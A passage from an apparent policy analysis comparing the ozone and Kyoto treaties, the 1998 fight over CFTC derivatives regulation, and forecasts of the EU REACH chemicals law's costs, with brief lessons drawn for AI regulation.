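It is harder to prove that the treaty caused the new research. The rise in patents became statistically significant only in 1989, after the treaty, the aircraft measurements and the Ozone Trends Panel, so companies may have been responding to all three. Pressure from shoppers is an unlikely explanation, because Dugoua found that patents rose about as much for chemicals that were not used in consumer products. Dugoua reports that the version published in 2025 also finds that the protocol increased innovation.

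Both sides are partly right about the substitutes. Chemists had known for decades which molecules might work, and by 1986 the industry accepted that it could develop substitutes within about five years. But companies still had to find out whether the chemicals were toxic, learn to make them cheaply and redesign equipment to use them. Governments were therefore relying on forecasts of both new technology and harm.

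### Kyoto and the 95–0 vote

The United States took the opposite position on climate change ten years later. In July 1997 the Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution 95–0, advising against signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit rich countries' emissions without requiring developing countries to limit theirs over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, set targets only for industrialised countries. President Clinton's administration signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it.

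Senators were voting on instructions to negotiators, five months before the Kyoto Protocol existed. President George W. Bush slightly overstated the vote's meaning when he later cited it as evidence of a consensus against the protocol itself. The Montreal Protocol would have failed the same test, because it gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, but senators approved it unanimously in 1988, so they can't have objected to every such exemption. Developing countries' growing share of greenhouse gas emissions probably made the Kyoto exemption seem more important.

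Sunstein thinks the main difference between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols was the balance of costs and benefits for the United States. He uses estimates that Kyoto would have cost the country $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits, in 1990 dollars. The cost could have been as low as $91 billion if all countries could trade emission permits, or as high as $852 billion if none could. The benefit would have been close to zero if the United States had acted alone. The $12 billion figure is small partly because Kyoto would have slowed warming only slightly, and it excludes the benefits of any stricter agreement that might have followed. Montreal's first targets were also modest, and governments tightened them within three years.

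These estimates come from a book published in 2000, so senators could not have read them in 1997. Sunstein accepts that most senators do not base their votes on such figures, but he argues that they had a rough sense of the costs and benefits. That seems plausible, though it makes his explanation hard to test.

### Which difference mattered most?

The evidence affected when governments acted more than which side they took. Britain and the United States had the same research in early 1987, but Britain wanted to "wait and learn" while the United States wanted deep cuts. Still, the deadlock of 1984 might have lasted for years without the ozone hole, because little else had changed.

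The price mattered to Reagan's officials, but a country's total costs and benefits don't show who gains and who loses. A commenter on Sunstein's paper argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* that such totals are of limited use for predicting what politicians will do. In Britain, for example, the public would also have benefited from less skin cancer, but the government listened to ICI, which had a great deal to lose. The company became more willing to accept limits once it saw that it could make money from substitutes.

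Who gained therefore seems to have mattered most, and that depended on the substitutes. Olson would expect producers to fight a law against their own product, but the largest producers could hope to sell the replacement, and the higher prices were spread thinly over everyone who bought a refrigerator. The prospect of substitutes also kept the agreement cheap enough for rich countries to pay poorer ones to join, as Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out. A coal company can't easily switch to making wind turbines, and Maxwell and Briscoe did not expect climate policy to have the same advantage.

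A frontier AI developer is better placed to adapt to regulation than a coal company, but worse placed than DuPont was. If a law stopped it from releasing a dangerous model, it could try to sell a safer one, and it might gain if its rivals could not build one. But DuPont could start from a list of known molecules. An AI developer has no equivalent, and nobody can promise legislators a safe substitute in five years.

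## Financial derivatives: Congress blocks a regulator before the 2008 crisis

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or the price of wheat. Traders buy and sell standard derivatives on exchanges, but two firms can also agree on one privately, or "over the counter". In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an independent federal agency chaired by Brooksley Born, asked whether its rules for these private contracts still suited a fast-growing market. Congress barred the agency from writing new rules for them that October, and in 2000 it removed most of the market from regulators' authority. The contracts contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, though people still disagree about how much.

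### How private contracts spread losses

*Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998) gives the example of a company that has borrowed at a variable interest rate and fears that rates will rise. It can make a "swap" with a bank, paying the bank a fixed rate and receiving the variable one. If the loan is $100 million, the fixed rate is 6% and the variable rate rises to 8%, the bank owes the company $2 million a year, which covers the extra interest.

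The $100 million is the swap's "notional" value, which neither side ever pays. The market's headline figures are so large because they count notional value. In mid-1997, members of the dealers' trade association reported contracts with a notional value of $28.7 trillion, but their market value was probably about 3% of that, or $860 billion.

On an exchange, a clearing house stands between the two sides and pays if one defaults. In a private swap, each side relies on the other to pay. A bank that makes one swap often makes an opposite one with another firm so that its gains and losses cancel out, which links firms that may never have dealt with each other.

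Suppose a fund owes Bank A $10 million, Bank A owes Bank B $10 million, Bank B owes Bank C $10 million, and Bank C owes its customers $10 million. Each bank also has $6 million of its own capital. If the fund fails and pays nothing, Bank A can pay only $6 million and goes bankrupt. Bank B covers the missing $4 million and survives. But if each bank had started with $3 million, Bank A would pay $3 million, Bank B $6 million and Bank C $9 million, so all three would fail.

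A regulator could make this less likely by requiring banks to hold more capital, making the fund hand over collateral in advance, or placing a clearing house between them. All of these measures cost firms money before anything has gone wrong.

### What the CFTC asked

American law generally required people to trade futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now) on regulated exchanges. In 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps between large or sophisticated parties if they tailored the terms to each deal and did not use a clearing house. The bans on fraud and manipulation still applied.

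The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a "concept release", invited public comments on whether the exemption needed to change. The notional value of the main contracts had grown by 154% since the end of 1994, some swaps had become fairly standard, and pension funds and school districts had lost money. The agency asked whether dealers should have to register, hold minimum capital, keep records, report their trades or follow sales rules.

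The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's 1998 concept release proposed no rule, and the agency said it had "no preconceived result in mind". Existing exemptions stayed in force, and any new restriction would apply only to contracts made after it was adopted. Before adopting a restriction, the agency would have had to publish a proposal and take comments again.

Some of its questions were about loosening the rules. The London Clearing House had asked for permission to clear swaps, which the 1993 exemption did not allow. So in 1998 part of the industry was asking for clearing, which Congress made compulsory for many swaps in 2010.

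### Three objections

The heads of the other main financial regulators objected the same day. Robert Rubin of the Treasury, Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve and Arthur Levitt of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expressed "grave concerns" in *Joint Statement by Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin* (1998). On 5 June they asked Congress to stop the CFTC from restricting swaps while the four agencies studied the market.

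Their most technical argument concerned legal uncertainty. In *John D. Hawke, Jr., Treasury Under Secretary for Domestic Finance*, Hawke explained that the CFTC could have authority over swaps only if many of them were futures. But the law did not let the agency exempt futures based on certain securities. If swaps on those securities were futures, they might be illegal, and a firm that had lost money on one could ask a court to cancel it. Regulators had avoided this question for a decade, and Hawke thought the release had reopened it. The SEC added that Congress had never meant the CFTC to use its exemption power to create a new set of rules.

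Born replied that the release did not change any contract's legal status. She also quoted a 1994 letter in which the heads of the same four agencies had told Congress that the CFTC could reconsider its exemptions and attach new conditions to them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* later concluded that a plain reading of the old law supported the CFTC's claim to authority. The Treasury was right that an unfavourable court ruling could have caused chaos, but Congress could have prevented that by declaring the contracts valid, without also stopping the CFTC from regulating them.

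The second objection was that business would move abroad. Summers said in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* that this had already begun. His examples were dealers who had reportedly stopped offering some products to farm businesses, companies that were delaying deals, and a software firm that had chosen Britain. He gave no estimate of how much business had left, and his information came largely from market participants. Born said her staff had seen no disruption and that, a week earlier, officials from all three opposing agencies had been unable to cite any evidence of it. She did not believe that "mere governmental examination" could damage a market worth trillions. Still, the threat to leave was more believable than in many industries, because two banks can sign a swap in London almost as easily as in New York.

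Summers also said there was "no clear evidence of a need for additional regulation", and that those who wanted rules had to show one. He said two usual reasons for regulating a financial market, protecting ordinary investors and preventing manipulation, did not seem to apply. Most parties to these contracts were large institutions, and it would be hard to corner the supply of an interest rate.

Born had evidence of harm. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated government programmes for Congress, had listed 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives, 58% of which reportedly involved concerns about how dealers had sold the products. Merrill Lynch had agreed to pay $400 million to Orange County, California, over sales of derivatives that had bankrupted the county. But these were mostly harms to customers, and 360 losses were few compared with the more than 600,000 contracts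 outstanding. They were weak evidence that one firm's failure could bring down others, a harm that was still only forecast.

Summers's two reasons for regulation also did not cover that danger. Sophisticated banks may protect themselves and still harm people who never signed a contract, as in the chain of three banks. Summers acknowledged that derivatives might worsen a sudden market fall, but treated this as a subject for further study. Greenspan told Congress that losses on derivatives "will mushroom" in the next serious downturn. He still opposed new rules, so he and Born disagreed less about whether losses would come than about what the government should do beforehand.

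The dispute was also about which agencies would have authority over this market. According to Born, officials from the other three agencies had testified in June that the CFTC's authority should pass to them. The SEC was working on its own rules for large dealers, and the proposed ban would not have stopped it. In March the four agencies' joint committee, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, had declined to study dealers' sales practices, partly because it had no budget of its own. Less than three months later, three of its members wanted it to do a much broader study.

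### A near miss in September

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose principals were famous in financial economics, nearly tested these forecasts. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (April 1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, described what had happened.

LTCM began 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital, and by August it held more than $125 billion of assets, mostly bought with borrowed money. It also had swaps with a notional value of more than $750 billion. The fund was betting that the price gap between safe and risky investments would narrow. When Russia stopped paying some of its debts on 17 August, investors rushed into safe assets and the gap widened. By the end of the month LTCM had $2.3 billion of capital left, so a further fall of less than 2% in the value of its assets would have wiped it out.

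Long-Term Capital Management's lenders and trading partners feared that a default would make everyone sell the same assets at once. On 23 September 1998, 14 firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks, but the firms supplied the money.

The Working Group found that LTCM's trading partners had mostly collected collateral for their current exposure, but none of them had checked the fund's overall position. This resembled the danger in the three-bank example, where each firm sees only its own contracts. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) found that the SEC and CFTC also had limited ability to identify this kind of risk.

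The rescue did not strengthen Born's position in Congress. In October, less than a month later, legislators used a large spending law to ban new CFTC rules for swaps until the end of March 1999. An earlier bill, *HR 4507*, could have blocked new rules until that September. The CFTC had already promised in July to propose nothing before Congress returned in 1999, so the moratorium added only about three months, but it turned a voluntary pause into a legal ban.

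The near miss was ambiguous. Private firms had paid for the rescue and the wider collapse had not happened, so someone who trusted the market could say that it had solved its own problem. The Working Group also blamed excessive borrowing rather than swaps in particular. Its report recommended more disclosure, better risk management and more power for regulators to collect information, but not direct regulation of hedge funds for the time being. American Banker's *Clinton Panel* noted the report's warning that such regulation could drive the funds offshore. Born signed the report along with the other three members.

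Some legislators saw the CFTC as part of the problem. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, the committee's chairman said he had asked in late 1998 for another study of derivatives, partly because LTCM had nearly collapsed and partly because the CFTC might regulate the market on its own.

### The 2000 Act

That study appeared in November 1999, after Born had left the CFTC. The Working Group, now including her successor, unanimously recommended excluding most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the law the CFTC enforced. Congress largely followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which it passed in December 2000 as part of another large spending bill. The act went further than the group's advice by exempting many energy contracts.

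The Act settled the legal question by making it much harder for anyone to cancel a swap as an illegal future. It also barred the SEC from regulating swaps on securities, except to police fraud and manipulation, and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to the contracts. By contrast, a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws failed in the Senate.

The Act mattered more than the moratorium because it was much harder to undo. Under the moratorium, the CFTC could have returned to its questions in the spring, but after the 2000 Act, regulators who grew worried about swaps would first have had to persuade Congress to change the law. The worldwide notional value of over-the-counter derivatives then rose from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to about $673 trillion in June 2008.

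### What the inquiry concluded

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to find the causes of the crisis. In its January 2011 report, the commission concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly, and called the 2000 Act "a key turning point".

The Commission was mainly concerned with credit default swaps, in which one side receives regular payments and promises to cover the loss if a borrower defaults. It argued that these swaps encouraged investors to buy risky mortgage securities, because the securities seemed to be insured. Banks also used the swaps to create new investments that copied the performance of mortgage securities, so several investors could lose money on the same home loans. The insurance company AIG had sold huge amounts of this protection without setting aside enough money to back it. When mortgage securities fell in value,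 AIG's customers demanded collateral that it did not have. The government committed more than $180 billion to AIG, partly because it feared that an AIG default would spread losses to other firms.

All six commissioners appointed by Democrats supported the report, and all four appointed by Republicans dissented. Three of the dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, listed ten causes and thought the majority had put too much weight on American deregulation. They pointed out that European countries with different rules also had housing bubbles and bank failures. This is good evidence against treating the 2000 Act as the main cause. It doesn't rule out derivatives as a cause, because they were traded across borders and European banks were among AIG's customers.

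The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy, which he said had encouraged some 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages. He did not think credit default swaps had spread losses widely among other firms, and he considered AIG an exception. His theory could explain why so many mortgages went bad, but it doesn't explain why an insurance company could promise to cover the losses without holding enough money to pay them. AIG might look less exceptional if the government had let it default.

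### Rules after the harm

In July 2010, six months before the inquiry published its report, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which split authority over swaps between the CFTC and the SEC. Firms must send many standard swaps through a clearing house, trade them on approved platforms and report them to a central database. Dealers must register and meet capital requirements, and collateral rules apply to many swaps that stay outside clearing houses. Companies that use swaps to reduce ordinary business risks can often avoid the clearing requirement.

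Several of these rules covered subjects that the CFTC had asked about in 1998, including registration, capital and reporting. By then, an enormously costly crisis had provided the evidence that Summers wanted. The old objections returned within a few years. The Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives* describes a House bill from 2015–16, H.R. 2289, that would have required the CFTC to do more cost-benefit analysis. The bill would also have treated the rules of the eight largest foreign swaps markets as comparable to American ones unless the CFTC found otherwise.

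### Would Born's questions have prevented the crisis?

The CFTC never proposed a rule in 1998, so no one can judge how well it would have worked. The agency might have relaxed the exemption, or adopted record-keeping duties that did little to limit risk. Most contracts in the market were interest-rate and currency contracts, which were not the main problem in 2008. Credit default swaps were still rare in 1998, and the dangerous ones on mortgage securities came later. AIG also ran much of its swaps business from London, so an American rule might not have covered it, or might have pushed more of the business there.

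A reporting rule could still have revealed how much protection AIG was selling, and a capital or collateral rule could have made it sell less. But regulators would have had to extend such rules to the new contracts and understand the reports. The case against the 2000 Act is stronger than the case for any rule Born might have written, because the Act took away regulators' power to respond as the market changed.

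The larger limitation is that people remember this dispute because the warning proved right. Suppose regulators gave 100 similar warnings over several decades and ten came true. A history of financial disasters might include only those ten, so its readers would think regulators' warnings were always right. The warnings about recombinant DNA had the opposite outcome, and a history of false alarms would mislead in the other direction.

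Researchers could estimate how often such warnings prove right by first listing every request financial regulators made over, say, 20 years to oversee a new product, then checking what happened to each market. They would also need to count what the rules cost when the warning was wrong, which nobody can learn from the derivatives case because the rules were never written.

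## European chemicals law: forecasts of cost and what firms later paid

The European Union's law on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH) took effect, unlike the CFTC's derivatives rules. The EU adopted it in December 2006, after five years in which officials, industries and campaigners published rival forecasts of its cost. Some of these forecasts can now be compared with what firms paid.

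### Who has to prove what

Before REACH, the rules for a chemical depended on when it came onto the market. Companies had to test substances introduced after 1981, even those sold in small quantities. About 100,000 older substances could stay on sale without tests unless an authority chose to investigate one. *Analysis of the costs and benefits of the new EU chemicals Policy* (Ostertag, Marscheider-Weidemann and colleagues, 2004), a study for Germany's environment agency, reports that the EU had assessed only about 40 of them since 1993. Only a fifth of the older substances had enough public data for even a basic screening, so for most of them nobody knew whether there was a harm to regulate.

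REACH requires any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it. For example, a firm that had made and sold 50 tonnes of a solvent every year since 1970 had to send the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier on the solvent's properties and uses by 2018, or stop selling it. Because the firm made more than ten tonnes a year, it also had to assess the solvent's safety. If the solvent was hazardous, the firm had to work out how people might be exposed to it and tell its customers how to use it safely. Larger quantities require more tests and had earlier deadlines, in 2010 and 2013.

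The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) describes REACH as shifting the burden of proof to industry, but the shift varies across the law. For registration, a company has to produce evidence, but it does not have to persuade anyone that the substance is safe, and the authorities need not check every dossier. Authorisation comes closer to reversing the burden. Once the EU lists a substance, such as one that causes cancer, as needing authorisation, companies must stop using it by a set date unless they can justify an exception. For a restriction, which can limit or ban a substance, the authorities still have to show that the risk is unacceptable.

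### From €2 billion to millions of jobs

In its main forecast, published in October 2003, the Commission expected chemical companies to pay €2.3 billion over 11 years, including €1.25 billion for tests and €300 million in fees. Adding the costs to companies that use chemicals brought the total to €2.8–5.2 billion. Ackerman and Massey recalculated the costs independently in *The True Costs of REACH*. The news service edie reported their estimate of the direct cost as about €3.5 billion.

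Industry groups expected far worse. The consultancy Arthur D. Little studied Germany for the German industry federation, and the consultancy Mercer studied France for the French chemical industry. The table gives their results as reported by Ostertag and colleagues, along with two figures from *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* by ChemSec, a group that campaigns for stricter chemicals rules.

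| Forecast | Area | Predicted cost or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2003 | EU | €2.3 billion direct; €2.8–5.2 billion in total |
| Ackerman and Massey | EU | €3.5 billion direct |
| European chemical industry association, first estimate | EU | €20–30 billion in total |
| Mercer | France | €28 billion of national output a year for ten years; 360,000 jobs |
| Arthur D. Little, 2004 version | Germany | 2.7–3.3% of industry's gross production value; 1–1.23 million jobs |
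| Arthur D. Little, worst case | Germany | 6.4% of gross value added; 2.35 million jobs |

The output Mercer estimated France would lose in a single year is more than five times the Commission's highest estimate of compliance costs for the whole EU over 15 years. These are different measures, but that cannot explain a gap this large.

### Why the forecasts differed

Some of the difference came from how many substances companies were expected to stop selling. The European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003) used an economic model in which a producer drops a substance if registering it would cost more than the substance is worth. The model predicted that 1–2% of substances would disappear, or 0.5% of the market by value. Mercer asked companies which substances they would register and estimated that 10–30% would be lost. Germany's chemical industry association expected to lose 20–40%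 of substances made in quantities of 10–100 tonnes.

Ostertag and colleagues point out that Mercer's updated study covered only 14 companies, chosen because the law would affect them heavily. A substance also stays on the market if one producer drops it but another keeps making it. They did not find the Commission's model very useful either, because it treated all industries alike. The Commission admitted there was no fully reliable way to calculate the costs to companies that use chemicals.

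The industry studies then added the knock-on effects of these costs across the economy. Arthur D. Little estimated how much production each industry would lose from higher chemical costs and delays, and extended the result to the whole country with a model that did not account for companies adapting.

In textiles, the estimated loss depends heavily on whether mills can replace the chemicals they lose. The Commission put chemicals at about 5.6% of the industry's turnover, or €5.60 for every €100 of cloth. If a tenth of those chemicals disappeared, nothing could replace them and output fell in proportion, the loss would be €10. If the mill could buy substitutes that cost 50% more, the loss would be 28 cents. The loss would vary by product, since some finishes may have no good substitute. According to edie, Ackerman and Massey put the indirect costs at one and a half times the direct costs,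 and calculated from Arthur D. Little's figures a ratio of 650 times.

In February 2003, economists and chemicals experts examined the first version of the Arthur D. Little study at a conference, which Umweltbundesamt's *Methodological problems of assessing the economic impacts of EU chemicals policy* summarises. They had several objections:

- The study had no baseline. About a third of the substances in use would probably be replaced within ten years anyway.
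- Some of its industry data came from interviews with one to three people, mostly from companies and trade associations that feared the law.
- It turned interviewees' rankings of competitive pressure into precise quantities, as if a score of four meant twice as much pressure as a score of two.
- In one scenario, delays caused up to 90% of the lost production, although existing chemicals could stay on sale while companies registered them.

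These are serious flaws, and the experts concluded that the forecasts of lost output and jobs were unreliable. But they valued the detailed work on textiles, which had helped show where the draft law would cause hardship. The list of participants includes nobody from Arthur D. Little or the industry federation, so the study's defenders had no chance to respond.

The Commission optimistically assumed in its forecast that computer models would soon predict a chemical's effects from its structure and replace many laboratory tests. It warned that slower progress could add €0.9 billion. The consultancy Ecofys reviewed 36 studies and put the direct cost at €4 billion. According to edie, this estimate was higher than the Commission's mainly because of a different assumption about these models.

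### What changed before adoption

The European Commission set out its plans in 2001 and published a draft for comment in May 2003. It received about 6,000 comments and had greatly reduced the requirements by October. It exempted polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, until it had a practical way to choose which ones to register. It also reduced the tests for substances made in quantities under ten tonnes, and freed about 20,000 of the 30,000 substances due for registration from a full assessment of how people might be exposed. In a memo that month, the European Commission (2003) said the changes had cut the direct cost by more than €10 billion, over four-fifths of the original figure.

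Ostertag and colleagues write that objections from industry associations, at a time of slow growth, led to a "significant weakening" of the draft. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany also warned the Commission in September 2003 about the burden on industry. Environmental groups lobbied for the law. Greenpeace noted in *REACH impact assessment exposes industry scaremongering* (2003) that a cost of €2.3 billion over 11 years was only 0.05% of the chemical industry's turnover.

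The US government lobbied against the plans too, because American exporters' chemicals would need registering. According to a 2004 report by Democratic staff in the House of Representatives, the State Department sent cables instructing American diplomats to raise objections, drawing on arguments from the chemical industry. In June 2006 the American mission in Brussels joined those of other exporting countries in asking for further changes. European companies and governments wanted many of the same cuts, so it is hard to say what the American pressure achieved.

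The European Parliament and national governments made more changes before adopting the law. They reduced the data required for many substances made in the smallest quantities. Parliament had wanted companies to replace the most dangerous substances wherever a safer alternative existed, but the final text lets a company keep using some of them if it shows that it can control the risk adequately. Legislators also required companies registering the same substance to share data from animal tests, so that nobody repeated the tests unnecessarily.

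These changes make the industry forecasts harder to judge. If a forecast of the May draft's cost persuades officials to remove the most expensive parts, the cost of the final law can't show whether the forecast was right. This is a weaker defense of the 2004 versions of the German and French studies, which accounted for the October cuts and still predicted enormous losses.

### What firms paid

The European Commission underestimated the direct cost. A staff paper with its 2018 report put registration costs for the first two deadlines at €2.3–2.6 billion, compared with a forecast of €1.7 billion. The paper's figure of about 35% for the overrun is based on the lower estimate; the higher one gives 53%. Companies had by then spent roughly what the Commission had expected all three deadlines to cost, and the costs of the last deadline, in May 2018, were still to come.

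The staff paper attributed the overrun partly to compulsory data sharing, which the original forecast had left out. Companies making the same substance had to find each other, agree on what the existing tests were worth and divide the costs. In one survey, official fees made up only 14% of the cost of registering substances made in quantities of 100–1,000 tonnes.

The industry's largest forecasts look much less accurate. The Commission found that companies had registered their chemicals on time, with "no major disruptions of the market". Employment in Germany grew by several million in the decade after REACH took effect. It might have grown faster without the law, but a loss of even one million jobs should have left clearer signs.

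A finding of "no major disruptions" does not confirm the forecast that 1–2% of substances would be withdrawn, because it does not count withdrawals. By December 2017 companies had registered about 17,000 substances, far fewer than the 30,000 expected, but the deadline for substances made in small quantities had not yet passed. Even a final total would not show how many substances companies withdrew because of the law, since the 30,000 was itself an estimate and companies often stop making chemicals for other reasons.

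Small firms have more reason to complain, because registration can cost more per kilogram for substances sold in small quantities. For example, a €50,000 dossier for a substance sold at five tonnes a year would add €1 a kilogram over ten years, while a €250,000 dossier for one sold at 500 tonnes a year would add 5 cents. The EU charged small firms lower fees, but fees still sometimes made up half or more of their costs for simple registrations. The Commission found that its support for small firms had worked, although many considered the safety data sheets too technical and burdensome. It also thought further study was needed on whether firms could afford to register substances made in small quantities.

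The Commission was reviewing a law it had proposed, so its praise deserves some caution. But it acknowledged that many dossiers had important gaps and that companies had little incentive to update them. Making producers supply the evidence does not ensure that the evidence is good, and a law that relies on AI developers' own safety reports could have the same problem.

### How far anyone has measured the benefits

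The Commission expected REACH to produce health benefits worth about €50 billion over 30 years. A later study put the environmental benefits at up to €50 billion over 25 years, assuming that REACH would cut the costs of chemical pollution by 10%, according to a summary reposted by Pick-upau (2006). In 2018 the Commission said the benefits seemed to justify the costs, but it was repeating the old forecast, a total of about €100 billion, because most of the data needed to check it did not exist. Cancers can take decades to appear, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the law.

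The evidence is better for restrictions, because each one deals with a known danger. The Commission estimated that nine of them brought more than €380 million a year in health and environmental benefits, at a cost of about €170 million. ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions* later estimated that the benefits were at least four times the costs, with health benefits of around €2.1 billion a year. These calculations come from the bodies that run the system and rely on estimates of how much illness each restriction prevents.

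Registration costs industry the most, and its benefits are much harder to measure. In a survey for the Commission, 53% of companies said REACH had improved how they managed risks in the workplace. But companies may exaggerate their improvements, and knowing about a danger helps only if somebody acts on it. The benefits of AI laws that mainly require disclosure are hard to measure for the same reasons.

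### Are costs usually overestimated?

REACH is only one law, but Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 other rules, many of them from US environmental and workplace safety agencies. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. An earlier version of the paper found a smaller imbalance, with 12 of 25 too high and six too low, so the result depends somewhat on which rules the researchers included.

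Harrington and colleagues found that a rule that costs less than forecast is often not a better bargain than legislators expected. Many forecasts of total cost were too high because the rules achieved less than expected. Either some companies did not comply, or officials had misjudged what would happen without the rule. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend €1 million each on filters, but only 60 install them. The total cost is 40% below the forecast, but the benefit is probably lower too, and each filter still costs €1 million.

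For the environmental and workplace rules, forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were often accurate, and those that were wrong were too high about as often as too low. But for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, unit costs were consistently lower than expected, and unforeseen innovation seems to have been an important reason. Companies that can choose how to comply have a reason to look for cheaper methods, as electronics firms did when they had to replace CFCs.

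ChemSec (2004) also argues that forecasters underrate innovation, and accuses trade associations of inflating costs on purpose. *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) attributes American agencies' overestimates to poor data, cautious assumptions and a failure to allow for change. Both publications argue for regulation, so they may stress cases that support it. The industry forecasts for REACH fit ChemSec's account, but the Commission's own forecast was too low, so legislators can't correct every estimate by reducing it.

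Later work found that forecasts of benefits are unreliable too. The research group Resources for the Future carried out 34 retrospective reviews of environmental rules. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, regulators overestimated the benefits by at least 25% in ten of 22 cases, underestimated them in six and were fairly accurate in six. Researchers can study only the rules for which someone later collected data, and those may not be typical.

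A more basic criticism is that these comparisons leave out some of the most important costs. Researchers can add up what companies spent on tests and filters, but they can't easily measure the loss from a product that nobody developed. For example, a European Commission study of the cumulative cost of chemicals rules excluded business that companies had forgone. The verdict on REACH has the same problem, because Arthur D. Little attributed most of the losses in one scenario to delay, while the Commission's best figures are for registration. Registration spending therefore can't show that a forecast of lost innovation was wrong.

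The evidence on innovation is mixed. REACH diverted some research staff to compliance, but it also relaxed the rules for new substances by raising the registration threshold from ten kilograms a year to one tonne and widening the exemption for research. The Commission concluded that these changes had encouraged companies to develop new chemicals. In one survey, 23% of firms said they had launched products or services using knowledge gained from compliance.

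### When delay is the main cost

Delay could matter much more for AI than it did for chemicals. A three-month delay takes up just over 1% of the life of a chemical that sells for 20 years, but a quarter of the life of an AI model that its developer replaces after a year. The experts who criticised Arthur D. Little accepted that delay could hurt industries with short product cycles, at least where companies needed permission to use a substance.

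Even so, a delay costs a developer less than the new model's full earnings, because it can keep selling its old model. Suppose the old model earns €10 billion a year and the new one would earn €12 billion. A three-month delay then costs the developer €0.5 billion, not the €3 billion the new model would have earned in that time. That would still be far more than the few million euros a year a safety team might cost. The loss would grow if customers moved to a competitor that did not have to wait, and shrink if the law delayed every company in the market.

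Whether a law causes any delay depends on its design, so a single forecast for "AI regulation" would hide differences between laws. REACH let companies keep selling existing chemicals while they registered them, and the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires should rarely delay a release. A requirement to wait for an outside assessor's approval could delay releases, particularly if there were too few assessors.

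Legislators also need to know what a forecast assumes would happen without the law. CCIA's $600 billion estimate of the benefits of federal preemption, for instance, included growth that AI might have brought anyway. Legislators should also ask which version of the bill a forecast describes, since the Commission's changes to REACH removed most of its direct cost in five months.

Researchers could measure delay better than they did for chemicals if they started before a law took effect. They could record when each developer finished training a model, when it completed its own safety tests, and when it released the model in places with and without the law. If the gap between testing and release was longer only where the law applied, that would suggest the law had caused a delay. Developers might hold back a product because of privacy rules or a shortage of computing power, so researchers would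 need to ask them for the reason at the time, before anyone had an interest in blaming the new law.
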